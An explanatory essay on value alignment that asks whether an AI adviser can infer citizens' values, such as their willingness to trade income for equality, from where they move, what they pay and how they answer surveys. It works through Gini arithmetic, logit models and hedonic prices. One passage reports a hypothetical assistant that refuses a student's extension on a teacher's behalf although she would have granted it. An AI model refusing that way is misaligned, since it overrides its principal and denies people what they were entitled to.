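# Inferring What AI Systems Should Output from How Citizens Behave

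## Reading values from what citizens do

Some questions people ask AI systems depend on values as well as facts, such as how much growth a country should give up for more equal incomes. To answer them, a system needs a standard for a correct answer. Finding that standard is part of value alignment, the branch of AI research that tries to make systems act in line with what people care about. One proposal derives the standard from how citizens behave. If citizens keep moving to places with more equal incomes, the system infers that they value equality and answers accordingly. The method comes from economics, where scholars have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s and from where people move since the 1950s.

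### Two plans for a region

Suppose a ministry asks its AI adviser which of two plans for a region is better. Today half of the region's workers earn 20,000 a year and the other half earn 60,000. The growth plan would raise the richer half to 80,000 and leave the poorer half at 20,000. The levelling plan would raise the poorer half to 27,000 and the richer half to 63,000.

| | Poorer half | Richer half | Average income | Gini coefficient |
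|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 |
| Growth plan | 20,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 | 0.30 |
| Levelling plan | 27,000 | 63,000 | 45,000 | 0.20 |

The Gini coefficient measures income inequality. It is 0 when all incomes are equal and comes close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything. To compute it, take the gap between every person's income and every other person's, average those gaps, and divide by twice the mean income:

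G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here the x's are the incomes, n is the number of people and μ is the mean. Suppose two people have incomes of 1 and 3. The double sum includes their gap of 2 twice, which makes 4. The divisor is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, so the Gini coefficient is 1/4. The region today has the same coefficient, because its two halves also earn in the ratio of 1 to 3 and only the ratios matter. A Gini point is one hundredth on this scale.

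The growth plan offers 5,000 more in average income than the levelling plan, but inequality is ten Gini points higher. Even perfect forecasts of every income in the region would not tell the adviser which plan is better. Two officials could accept all the figures in the table and still rank the plans differently, without either making a measurement error, because they disagree about how much average income to give up for less inequality. The levelling plan is better if reducing inequality by one Gini point is worth more than 500 a year in average income, and the growth plan is better if it is worth less.

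Economists have formulas that combine both columns into one number, but any such formula already includes a rate of exchange between them. In 1976, Amartya Sen proposed multiplying average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. On that measure the levelling plan wins, by 36,000 to 35,000. If the penalty for inequality is halved, the growth plan wins, by 42,500 to 40,500. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, because it can't be worked out from the income statistics.

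### The argument from conduct

The proposal fills the gap with a fact of another sort, a fact about citizens. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. The correct output on a question of value is the one that follows from what citizens value.
2. Citizens' conduct shows what they value.
3. An observer can record that conduct.
4. So an AI system can infer the correct output from records of conduct.

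For the region, the records might be a population register and tax returns. Suppose the adviser calculates from these, after adjusting for wages, rents and other factors, that people who move typically give up 700 a year to live with one Gini point less inequality. This willingness to pay exceeds 500, so the adviser recommends the levelling plan. If it had been 300, the adviser would have recommended growth.

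The premises need different kinds of support. Premise 1, that the ministry should be guided by what its citizens care about, is a value judgment, so no amount of data could establish it. Whether it is true is a question for moral and political philosophy. The rest of the proposal relies on observation. The proposal therefore assumes an "ought" explicitly at the start rather than deriving one from an "is".

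Premise 2 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people's values have some effect on what they do, which hardly anyone would deny. The argument needs the strong reading, on which an observer can infer people's values from what they do. But a family that moves to a more equal town may have moved for a job, a cheaper flat or an ageing parent, so the move alone doesn't show that they value equality.

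Premise 3 is mostly a practical matter for changes of address. But people can move only to places that exist, so if no region within reach has a coefficient as low as 0.20, nobody's move is direct evidence about the levelling plan.

### Preferences and the values behind them

If a nurse moves from a region with a Gini coefficient of 0.30 to a more equal one with 0.25, an observer can infer a revealed preference, which is one shown by a choice with real consequences. If she tells an interviewer that she would like smaller income gaps, she reports a stated preference. Her idealized preference is the one she would have if she were informed and reasoned well. Perhaps she would have stayed had she known that her old region was about to raise its minimum wage. The AI safety textbook section *Preferences* makes the same distinctions and reserves "idealized" for preferences that people would hold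 with perfect information and judgment.

Stated and revealed preferences can differ widely. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, cite survey data in which fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while more than 90 per cent of women who receive that diagnosis do. Women who agree to a test may differ from those who only answer a survey, but it is hard to attribute so wide a gap to that difference alone. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that survey answers that clearly conflict with behaviour offer only a limited basis for policy.

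A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges things better or worse, and many particular preferences may come from it. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels: values hold across situations, goals are what a person pursues in a given task, and preferences rank the options at hand. They imagine a teacher who has always refused thesis extensions because consistency matters to her. While she is away, a student asks for an extension after a family emergency, and her digital assistant refuses on her behalf, though she would have granted it. The assistant had a full and accurate record of her conduct and had identified consistency as one of her values, but it lacked information about how she weighed consistency against care for a student in trouble.

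The two regional plans raise the same problem. A worker from the poorer half who prefers the levelling plan may care about equality, or may want the extra 7,000 a year. The preference is the same in both cases, but the adviser can learn something about equality from it only in the first.

What people choose for themselves can also differ from the rule they would choose for everybody. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey in which 76 per cent of participants wanted driverless cars to save the most lives in a crash. The same participants rated their willingness to buy a driverless car on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for a car that might sacrifice them and 50 for one that would protect them and their families. The survey compared two stated preferences, since it measured willingness to buy rather than actual purchases. It is still relevant to the ministry's case, because people choose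 for themselves when they move house, while a regional plan applies to everybody.

### From shopping baskets to towns

The American economist Paul Samuelson laid the foundation for this approach in a 1938 article on consumer choice. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B. By buying A, she ranks it above B. If she buys B on another day, at different prices, when she could still have afforded A, her choices contradict each other. Samuelson showed that much of the theory of demand follows from assuming only that shoppers avoid such contradictions. He named the approach "revealed preference" ten years later.

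Samuelson wanted to free economics from talk of satisfaction inside the shopper's head, which nobody could measure. The AI proposal uses his consistency test for nearly the opposite purpose, to learn from people's choices about a standard they carry in their heads. The test alone does not justify this step, because it can show that a shopper ranks A above B but not why.

Equality also differs from groceries in that nobody can buy a private amount of it. Everyone in a town lives with the same Gini coefficient, much as everyone has the same street lighting. Such goods puzzled economists in the 1950s because a person who expects others to pay for the lighting has a reason to understate how much she wants it. Charles Tiebout proposed a way around this in 1956. Towns differ in their taxes and public services, and residents settle where the mix suits them best, so their choice of town reveals their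 demand for public goods, just as a purchase reveals demand for groceries.

Tiebout's theory explicitly assumes that residents can move freely, know how every town differs, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them to a place. Real movers don't fully meet any of these conditions. Inequality adds another complication because it depends partly on who moves in, so a council can't set a town's Gini coefficient the way it sets the number of street lamps.

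### The idea in AI ethics

The inference from conduct entered AI ethics through a dispute over who should choose a machine's morals. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first online in 2017, examined designs in which an AI system acts on the combined ethical views of society and not on views that its designers picked. Their appeal is largely procedural: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so a handful of programmers should not build in their own opinions. Baum's reply is that society has no single combined view waiting for discovery. Designers have to take three decisions before the machine observes anybody:

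- standing, or whose values the system counts;
- measurement, or how it finds out what each of those people values;
- aggregation, or how it combines their values into one.

Revealed preference is one way to measure people's values, alongside voting, buying and selling, surveys, interviews and brain imaging. These procedures can give different results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses, some based on behaviour and others on surveys. The rates ranged from minus 6 per cent, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing, and much of the spread seems to come from the procedures themselves. A ministry that tells its adviser to watch where people move is therefore making an ethical choice. Baum counts this against the whole approach, but the objection is stronger against designers who hoped to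 stay neutral than against a ministry that picks its measure openly and is ready to defend it.

Philosophers who write about alignment have since listed revealed preferences among several things an AI system might follow, along with a person's instructions, intentions, interests, values, and the preferences she would have if rational and informed. Savulescu and colleagues came closest to the procedure at issue here when they suggested that machine learning and large datasets could recover values from related behaviour. For instance, one could infer the value of a life from how much a society spends on preventing road accidents, or from the point at which doctors limit treatment. They would have deliberators test the resulting number against ethical principles rather than let it settle policy.

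In the technical literature, preferences have largely replaced values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read and scored 94 papers on value alignment. According to the summary by Hegemann and colleagues, 82 per cent of them treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Smart and colleagues found the papers by starting from four much-cited works, collecting 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and keeping those in which values were a central concern. The four works belong to the line of research that trains models on human judgments of their output, so one would expect a high share of the papers citing them to be based on preferences. The 82 per cent figure therefore describes that line of research better than it describes thinking about AI and values in general.

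The figure also does not mean that the field already learns from conduct. Smart and colleagues correctly trace the usual training methods back to revealed preference theory, but a paid rater who clicks on the better of two chatbot answers does not have to live with the result. By the strict definition, such a click is closer to a stated preference than to an action such as moving house.

The philosophical paper *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Preferences therefore carry information about all three and can serve as proxies for values, but they should not themselves be the target of alignment. On this view, the adviser may treat migration as evidence of how much equality matters to people, but its task does not include giving the movers what they prefer. How much choices reveal is an empirical question.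 In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared people's written instructions to an AI with records of their choices, and found that as few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the instructions did. Participants often misjudged which approach was more accurate. The experiment supports using choices to predict preferences, but it does not show that choices reveal values.

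The migration example, like the two plans, is an illustration, and reasoning this way does not guarantee the same result. A post on a managerial economics blog, *Revealed Preference* (2025), applies the same reasoning to housing and concludes that people like inequality. It draws on research by Douglas Coate of Rutgers University, who found that inequality in favour of a community's better-off residents did not lower the sale prices of two-bedroom homes. This is weak evidence that people like inequality, since rich neighbours may bring good schools. The post also quotes a summary of psychological work in which people preferred unequal shares as long as they thought the allocation fair. If that is right, an adviser that labels every such choice "equality" may be misnaming a response to fairness.

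Carrying out the proposal requires taking its steps in order. The analyst first decides whether to ask people or watch them, then estimates from where people move what they would give up for more equality, and checks the estimate against the evidence on migration and house prices. A learning system can then extend the inference to more behaviour than an analyst could handle. Next, the analyst has to consider people who deny the value they seem to act on, decide whose choices count, and finally ask whether a preference that citizens share makes the adviser's answer correct.

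## Asking people or watching them

An analyst who wants to know how much citizens value equality could ask them. The usual argument for watching them instead is that people report inaccurately. They adjust their answers to look good or to influence the result, say they would pay sums that they never would, and often don't know why they act as they do. Researchers have measured some of these errors well and others hardly at all, and not all of them are reasons to prefer watching behavior.

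### How inaccurate are the answers?

Swiss referendums allow a direct check on whether people shade their survey answers to look good, because citizens vote in secret and pollsters then ask them how they voted. Funk (2013), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*, compared survey answers with official results for 184 referendums between 1987 and 2007. The gap was widest on topics such as immigration and international integration, where some voters may not have wanted to admit their views to an interviewer. Part of the gap may also come from who agrees to an interview. Whatever the cause, the gap varies by subject, so no single correction fits them all, and an analyst can't use votes on immigration to estimate how far people shade their answers about equality.

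Economists have studied imaginary payments much more closely. They typically ask one group what it would pay for something, make another group actually pay, and divide the first average by the second. A ratio above 1 means people overstated what they would pay, which is known as hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) collected 462 such ratios from 87 studies. The median was 1.41, so the typical overstatement was about 40 per cent, but a few very large ones raised the mean to 2.11. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average overstatement of 21 per cent across 77 studies.

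Errors of this size can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the ministry's adviser had got its figure of 700 a year per Gini point from a survey instead of records of moves. Dividing by 1.21 gives 579, which is still above the 500 at which the two regional plans tie, but dividing by 1.41 gives 496, so the adviser should switch to the growth plan. However, these ratios come from goods that experimenters could sell for real money. Equality can't be sold to respondents, so the right divisor for it is unknown.

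Better questions shrink the bias. A researcher can warn respondents that people tend to overstate (a "cheap talk" script), count only the answers they feel sure of, or convince them that the results will affect a real decision. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the median ratio was 1.08 where researchers used such a technique and 1.58 where they did not. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, drew on 131 studies and also found that these techniques help. In their data, the bias was also smaller in choice experiments, in which people pick between described options instead of naming a price. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that, for consumer goods, methods that work out a price from people's choices overstated it by about 10 percentage points more than asking outright. This disagreement matters here because researchers who put a price on equality mostly use choice experiments.

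Unlike the other errors, strategic answers are deliberate. A shopper who suspects that a company will use the survey to set its price has a reason to name a low figure. A well-paid respondent who expects the ministry to act on the results has a reason to play down how much she cares about equality. For things they can sell, economists remove this incentive by making the price independent of the participant's answer. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a participant names the highest price she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the draw is no higher than her figure, she must buy at the drawn price; otherwise she can't buy. If a mug is worth 8 to her, her best answer is 8, because naming 5 could make her miss the chance to buy it for 6, and naming 10 could force her to pay 9.

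Researchers can't run such a lottery for a region's income distribution, and the size of the strategic error is poorly known even for shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt list this error among the drawbacks of asking people directly what they would pay, yet in their data direct questions came closer to real payments than indirect ones. People may have deliberately understated what they would pay, which would have offset some of the overstatement that hypothetical questions produce.

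Asking people for their reasons is riskier still. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked why. Psychologists usually cite this as evidence against self-reports. It is equally a problem for inferring preferences from behavior, since an observer who recorded only the choices would have wrongly concluded that the shoppers preferred the right-hand stockings.

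Observing behavior does avoid the other errors. A family that pays a higher rent to live somewhere has actually spent the money. But the analyst can't see which feature of the place the family was paying for, and a well-designed survey is better at identifying that.

### Why a survey can isolate equality

An ordinary opinion poll doesn't have this advantage, because respondents fill in whatever the question leaves out from their own beliefs. Lara and Shores (2019), in *Identifying Preferences for Equal College Access, Income, and Income Equality*, show with a small model how much this can matter. Suppose a person supports an equality policy when the income she would give up for it exceeds the income she thinks it will cost. Let both amounts vary independently across the population, following exponential distributions with averages t for what people would give up and b for what they expect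 to lose. The expected share in favour is then

t / (t + b)

If people in one population would give up 600 on average and expect a cost of 600, half of them support the policy. If people in a second population would give up the same 600 but expect a cost of 1,800, only a quarter do. A pollster would report that the second population cares much less about equality, although the two have the same values and differ only in their beliefs about economics.

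A choice experiment largely removes the influence of those beliefs. Researchers describe two imaginary societies, with average income, inequality and other features drawn at random, and ask which one the respondent prefers. Over many pairs, the more equal society is richer about as often as it is poorer, so a tendency to choose it can't be a hidden preference for income. The researchers then estimate willingness to pay for equality by comparing how strongly choices respond to equality and to income. Respondents never have to name a price or explain themselves. They can also judge societies that don't exist yet, such as the region under the levelling plan.

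People can still imagine features that a random description leaves out. Someone who assumes an equal society is safe will choose it partly for its safety, unless the description also covers crime.

### A check against real votes

Switzerland also provides a good test of whether imaginary choices match real ones. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's characteristics, such as origin, age and education. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used those votes as a benchmark. In 2014 they showed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities invented applicants with seven characteristics modelled on the leaflets. They then compared how much each characteristic affected choices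 in the survey and in the ballots. The votes were much easier to interpret than house moves because the researchers knew what information the leaflets contained, whereas an analyst rarely knows what a mover knew.

In the real votes, coming from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia raised the rejection rate by about 15 to 19 percentage points compared with coming from the Netherlands. Survey respondents had a reason to hide such a bias, but they reproduced it almost exactly when they saw two applicants side by side in a table and could accept or reject each. Across 21 effects, estimates from this design differed from the real votes by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at most.

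Other designs did worse. When respondents read about one applicant at a time, in a paragraph much like the real leaflet, the survey showed no statistically significant origin penalty. Hainmueller and colleagues attribute this mainly to inattention, since 72 per cent of these respondents accepted everybody, compared with 56 per cent in the side-by-side design. A separate sample of university students and staff also showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. Even the best design underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting that voters would reject about 21 per cent of the actual applicants when they had rejected 37 per cent.

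The survey therefore measured how much each characteristic counts far more accurately than how often people say no. This is encouraging for the ministry's adviser, because willingness to pay for equality compares the effect of equality with that of income. But imaginary choices are least reliable for income, since respondents don't actually give any up. The choices in the Swiss leaflets didn't involve giving up income, so the test doesn't show whether a survey can measure its effect accurately.

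### What people say equality is worth

In a second experiment, reported in *Measuring Preferences for Income Equality and Income Mobility*, Lara and Shores surveyed 1,249 Americans in 2021. After a short training in the terms, each respondent chose four times between two societies. The descriptions gave the incomes of the bottom, middle and top groups, the overall average, the ratio of top to bottom incomes, and the share of children from the poorest fifth who leave it as adults. The average respondent would give up $2,744 of average income to lower the ratio by one unit, and $3,076 to move a metropolitan area 10 percentiles towards equality in the national ranking, which is a drop of 1.12 in the ratio.

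Self-interest seems to have had little effect on people's answers. Lara and Shores told some respondents that they might live in the society and others that they never would, and the two groups made nearly the same trade-offs. If people had answered strategically for their own financial gain, the groups should have differed.

Most of the value came from the bottom of the income distribution. Respondents would give up $4,414 of middle incomes to raise bottom incomes by $1,000, but only $56 to raise top incomes by the same amount. They wanted the poor to have more, which is not quite the same as wanting a smaller gap, and the Gini coefficient doesn't distinguish between the two. In the ministry's region, the levelling plan reaches 0.20 by raising both halves, but a plan that left the poorer half at 20,000 and cut the richer half to about 46,700 would also reach 0.20. Citizens who think like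 these respondents would welcome the levelling plan but have little reason to want the other one.

The figures are not very stable. Republicans would pay $2,029 per unit of the ratio in this experiment, and Democrats $1,220 more. In their 2019 paper, Lara and Shores found a price of $2,900 for a change of 1.66 units, or about $1,750 per unit, and Republicans' willingness to pay was close to zero. The descriptions differed mainly in that the earlier experiment covered access to college instead of income mobility.

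Equality looks less important in a larger survey. Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, asked people in eight countries, about 2,000 in most of them, to choose between societies that differed in seven features, including the respondent's own income, safety and free elections. In the most equal version, the top tenth earned more than twice the average income and the bottom tenth less than 0.6 times. In the least equal version, the multiples were 3 and 0.4. Changing a society from the most equal version to the least, roughly from Norway's level of inequality to Chile's, made respondents about 5 percentage points less likely to choose it. The effect was not statistically significant in Singapore and the United States. Free elections made respondents about 25 points more likely to choose a society in the United States and 49 points more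 likely in Argentina. Adsera and colleagues conclude that concern about inequality is generally low.

Concern about inequality is low compared with concern about elections, but not obviously low in money. Adding one national average income to the respondent's own pay raised the chance of choosing a society by 20 to 30 percentage points. Dividing the 5 percentage points for inequality by this, as Adsera and colleagues do for safety and elections, gives between a sixth and a quarter of an average income. On the region's average of 40,000, that is about 6,700 to 10,000 a year. The Gini coefficients of Norway and Chile differ by 15 to 17 points, so this is roughly 400 to 670 per Gini point. The conversion is crude, but the 500 that decides between the ministry's plans is well inside the range.

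The weak American result seems to conflict with that of Lara and Shores, but the descriptions may explain much of the difference. Respondents who have just sat through a training session on inequality, and who see little except incomes and mobility, will pay more attention to inequality than those who also have to weigh elections, safety, health care and their own pay.

Adsera and colleagues call their results revealed preferences. The label has some basis, since they infer the weights from people's choices rather than asking for them directly. But nobody had to live in the society they picked, so these are stated preferences in the sense that matters here. The label could mislead an AI system that gathers evidence from published research. If the system treats the results as evidence of behavior, it will skip the correction for hypothetical bias. And when it checks what people say against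 what they do, it will be comparing two sets of survey answers, and may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Other researchers treat inequality as a kind of risk. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 297 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two policies as if they were policymakers. One policy left everyone at the same level of life satisfaction. The other raised some people by one step and lowered the rest by one step, and respondents did not know which group they would be in. The researchers started with a 50% chance of losing and lowered it until the respondent accepted. If the highest chance of losing that someone accepts is p, they treat a step down as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a step up is good. The median ratio was 4, which corresponds to accepting a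 one-in-five chance of losing.

By this measure, 87 per cent were averse to inequality, and their aversion had no detectable correlation with their politics (−0.05). The American experiments did find a party gap, but Cooper and colleagues asked about life satisfaction, not income. A conservative and a socialist may agree that relieving misery comes first and still disagree about whether more equal incomes would relieve it.

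### When the method decides the answer

Even surveys that measure the same thing can give very different results. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, compare estimates of α, a standard measure of inequality aversion. An extra unit of income for someone who already has x counts in proportion to x^(−α). At α = 0 it counts the same for everyone, and at α = 1 it counts twice as much for a person with half the income. When researchers ask people whether to take money from a richer person and pass part of it to a poorer one, they usually get values between 0.1 and 0.5. When they ask people to choose between whole societies, the values range from 1 to over 3.

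Which of the ministry's two plans ranks higher depends on α. At α = 0.5, the welfare of a society is proportional to the sum of the square roots of its incomes. Taking one person from each half, the growth plan scores 141 + 283 = 424, ahead of the levelling plan at 164 + 251 = 415. At α = 1, the formula uses logarithms, which ranks the plans by the product of the two incomes. With incomes in thousands, levelling then comes out ahead, at 27 × 63 = 1,701 against 20 × 80 = 1,600. An adviser would therefore recommend growth if it relied on questions about redistribution, but levelling if it relied on comparisons of societies, and it could cite published surveys for either recommendation.

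Confusion also affects the estimate. Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 people in the United Kingdom how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels, and estimated α at 0.48. The estimate was slightly negative among the 21 per cent who said the questions made no sense to them, and above 0.6 among those who found the questions clearest.

Time preference, Baum's example, is the extreme case. A benefit of 100 ten years from now is worth 186 today at the lowest discount rate in those studies, minus 6 per cent a year, and nothing at the highest, which is infinite. The choice of study could therefore determine the answer to almost any question about the future. Whether the payments were real or imaginary probably explains little of this range. In the field experiment in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), people discounted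 the future about equally on average in both cases, though the imaginary choices varied more over the long term. Other details of the procedure must matter, along with what is at stake, such as money or health.

Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would drive fast, and one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Both measurements could be perfectly accurate, so measuring more carefully would not settle which one the car should follow. For the ministry, the choice of method depends on what the adviser needs to find out.

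| What the adviser needs to know | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many people will move, pay or vote a certain way | Watch | Surveys often get levels wrong, as with the 21 per cent of rejections predicted and the 37 per cent that occurred |
| How much equality counts apart from wages, rents and schools | Ask, with a choice experiment | Random descriptions separate features that real towns bundle |
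| What people think of a region more equal than any that exists | Ask | Nobody can move there |
| What equality is worth in money | Do both | A choice experiment isolates equality, and real payments help to show how far people overstate |
| Which rule people want for everyone | Do both, using secret ballots as the conduct | Moving house shows what people choose for themselves |

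## Estimating the value of equality from where people move

A population register records that a family moved from one town to another, but not how much they valued equality. To estimate that value from many such moves, economists use a choice model, a formula that calculates the probability of choosing each option from its features and the weights people put on them. An analyst can do the arithmetic for two towns by hand. Most of the difficulty comes from features the analyst leaves out.

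### From moves to weights

The usual choice model is the logit, which the American economist Daniel McFadden developed around 1970. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on work in psychology, and that in 1971 he applied the method to travel in Pittsburgh: how many trips people made, where they went and how they got there. The model gives each place a score V, which is a weighted sum of its features:

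V = a × income + g × equality + other features

Here income is in thousands of dollars, equality is the number of Gini points by which the place lies below some fixed level, and a and g are the weights. The model then adds a random term for whatever the analyst can't see, such as a sister who lives nearby, and assumes that each person picks the place with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and all follow a certain bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of choosing place i is

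P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

With only two places, A and B, this reduces to

ln(P_B / P_A) = V_B − V_A

The left side is the log-odds of choosing B, the logarithm of B's share divided by A's. If the two scores are equal, people split evenly between A and B, and if B's score is higher by 1, about 73% choose B. When there are many places and features, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded moves most probable.

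Statisticians already had formulas of this kind. According to the Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on his work, McFadden's contribution was to derive one from an economic theory in which each person chooses the best available option. The AI adviser needs that derivation to interpret the weights as people's preferences rather than just a summary of where they went.

The weights have no natural unit. A weight may be large because people care a lot about a feature or because few unseen influences disturb their choices. If the random terms doubled in size, every weight would halve even if preferences stayed the same. Dividing one weight by another removes this problem because the change scales both weights equally. The willingness to pay for equality is the weight on a Gini point divided by the weight on income.

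### Two towns

Suppose 55 per cent of movers choosing between two otherwise identical towns pick the one that pays $2,000 a year more. The log-odds of picking it are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201. Income is the only difference between the towns' scores, so each $1,000 has a weight of about 0.100.

Other movers choose between town A, with an income of $40,000 and a Gini coefficient of 0.45, and town B, with $38,000 and 0.35. Although B pays less, 60 per cent choose it. The log-odds in its favour are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405. They combine a loss of $2,000 with a gain of ten Gini points:

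0.405 = (−2 × 0.100) + 10g

This makes g about 0.0605. Dividing by 0.100 gives 0.605 thousand dollars, so the movers would give up about $600 a year for each Gini point. The calculation assumes that both groups of movers put the same weight on income.

Now suppose that homes in B also rent for $3,000 a year less. A dollar saved on rent is as good as a dollar earned, so moving to B leaves people $1,000 better off in money and not $2,000 worse off. The equation becomes

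0.405 = (1 × 0.100) + 10g

and the estimate falls to about $300. Each $1,000 of rent that the analyst overlooked takes another $100 off. At a rent gap of about $6,000 nothing is left, and cheap housing explains the whole preference for B.

Suppose the ministry now chooses between a plan that adds $1,500 of income and one that lowers the Gini by three points. Like the original pair, these plans are equally good if lowering the Gini by one point is worth $500.

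| Rent in B | Estimated value of one Gini point | Value of three points | Plan the adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in A | $600 | $1,800 | Less inequality |
| $3,000 lower | $300 | $900 | More income |
| $6,000 lower | About zero | About zero | More income |

An adviser that ignores a $3,000 rent gap therefore recommends the wrong plan. A gap of just over $1,000 a year, or about $90 a month, would be enough to change which plan is right.

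Rent is a confounder here, meaning that it varies with the feature under study and could explain the choice instead. Confounders can also hide a preference. If rents in B were $3,000 higher than in A and 60 per cent of movers still chose B, the correct figure would be $900, but an analyst who ignored rents would report $600.

### What more data can fix

Some of the uncertainty in such an estimate comes from the limited number of movers. With 1,000 movers in the income comparison, an observed share of 55 per cent is consistent with a true share of about 52 to 58 per cent. Because of this uncertainty alone, the first estimate, $600, could be anywhere from about $450 to $1,200. With 10,000 movers, the range narrows to about $540 to $700.

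The range extends further upwards than downwards because the weight on income is the divisor, and dividing by a very small number gives a very large one. Carson and Czajkowski show in *A New Baseline Model for Estimating Willingness to Pay* that the correctly calculated standard error of such a ratio is always infinite, since the estimated divisor has some chance of falling close to zero. Other specialists dispute parts of their argument. Either way, an adviser should report a lopsided range rather than a single figure with an equal margin on each side.

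A larger sample would not correct the error caused by leaving out rent. Data on a million movers would give a very precise estimate of $600, still twice the correct figure. Rent is easy to add because the analyst can look it up and already knows what a dollar is worth to movers. But suppose instead that town B has safer streets, and that every other town in the data is safer in exact proportion to how equal it is. The records would then fit people who want equality just as well as people who want safety. Even unlimited data of the same kind could not single out one explanation, a problem called a failure of identification.

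The logit formula can also mislead when another town becomes available. Suppose town C opens to movers and is nearly identical to B. People who liked B would probably split between the two, leaving A with 40 per cent and B and C with 30 per cent each. The logit model predicts 25 per cent for A and 37.5 per cent for each of the others, because it assumes that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever other towns are available. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives. An analyst who compared only A and B after C opened would find more people choosing A than B, and the same arithmetic as before would value a Gini point at about minus $90, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

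Economists can relax the assumption with a nested logit, which groups similar options together, or a mixed logit, which lets the weights differ between people. *Optimal Place-Based Transfers* (Ul Alam, Davis and Gregory, 2026) used an American survey to estimate where people would go if a local tax drove them out of a metropolitan area. About 29 per cent would stay in the same state, whereas the simple model implies that people would spread out in proportion to the population of each destination, and fewer than 4 per cent would stay.

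### House prices and wages

An analyst can also look for the value of equality in housing costs and wages. If people like a feature of a place, they bid up housing costs there, accept lower wages, or both.

*Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (Rosen, 1974) provides the theory for this method. A home is a bundle of features sold together at one price. By comparing many homes, an analyst can work out how much the price rises when one feature increases and the others stay the same, which is that feature's implicit price. A buyer looks for homes with more of the feature until a little more is no longer worth the extra price to her. At that point, the implicit price equals her willingness to pay for a little more of the feature.

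Each buyer therefore reveals her willingness to pay only at the level of inequality she chose. Suppose lowering the Gini coefficient by one point costs a buyer $400 a year in towns with a coefficient near 0.35 and $200 in towns near 0.45. Someone who settles at 0.35 shows that one point is worth $400 to her there. We can't tell from her purchase what she would pay at 0.45, or at the 0.20 that the ministry's levelling plan would reach. The buyers at 0.45 may have different tastes, so a line joining the two prices does not describe anyone's demand. Rosen warned that such data hold less information than people commonly think. He proposed a way to recover the underlying demand, but other economists criticized it heavily, as Williams (2015) notes in *Equalizing wage differentials*.

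In 1982 Jennifer Roback extended the theory to wages and rents together. If two towns differ only by ten Gini points, and the more equal one has rents $3,000 higher and wages $1,000 lower, its residents pay $4,000 a year for equality, or $400 a point. If equality also makes firms more productive, perhaps because colleagues trust each other more, employers would compete to be there, so wages might be $1,000 higher and rents $5,000 higher. Residents would still pay $4,000, but an analyst who looked only at wages would conclude that people need extra pay to live with equality. Roback showed that a pleasant feature raises rents whether or not it makes firms more productive, but if it does, wages can rise or fall.

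Like Tiebout's theory, the price method assumes that people are well informed and can move freely, so that nobody could gain by living elsewhere. Krupka and Donaldson point out in *Wages, Rents and Heterogeneous Moving Costs* that with moving costs, the results still hold for the marginal migrant, the person for whom moving is only just worthwhile.

For this reason, prices and moves can give different values for the same two towns. In the example with cheaper rents, a person is $1,000 a year better off in money in town B, so someone undecided between the towns must find everything else about B $1,000 worse. If equality is the only other difference the analyst knows of, the price method gives minus $100 a Gini point, whereas the logit gave plus $300. The logit averages over the movers' personal reasons for liking one town or the other. The price gap measures the combined value of equality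 and those personal reasons to the undecided person, and most of the movers who chose B liked it better than that person does. Williams makes the same point about unpleasant jobs, where the extra pay reflects only the marginal worker's preference and the average person who takes such a job may be far from indifferent.

### Separating equality from what comes with it

Confounders can also badly distort the price method, as studies of wages show. Williams describes a 1977 study in which Robert Lucas compared pay across American jobs. Work that required physical strength generally paid less than sedentary work, although one would expect employers to pay extra for it. Lucas suspected that people in sedentary jobs had skills missing from his data. Similarly, capable people earn more and spend some of the money on living in pleasant towns, so it can look as if residents give up no wages to live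 there.

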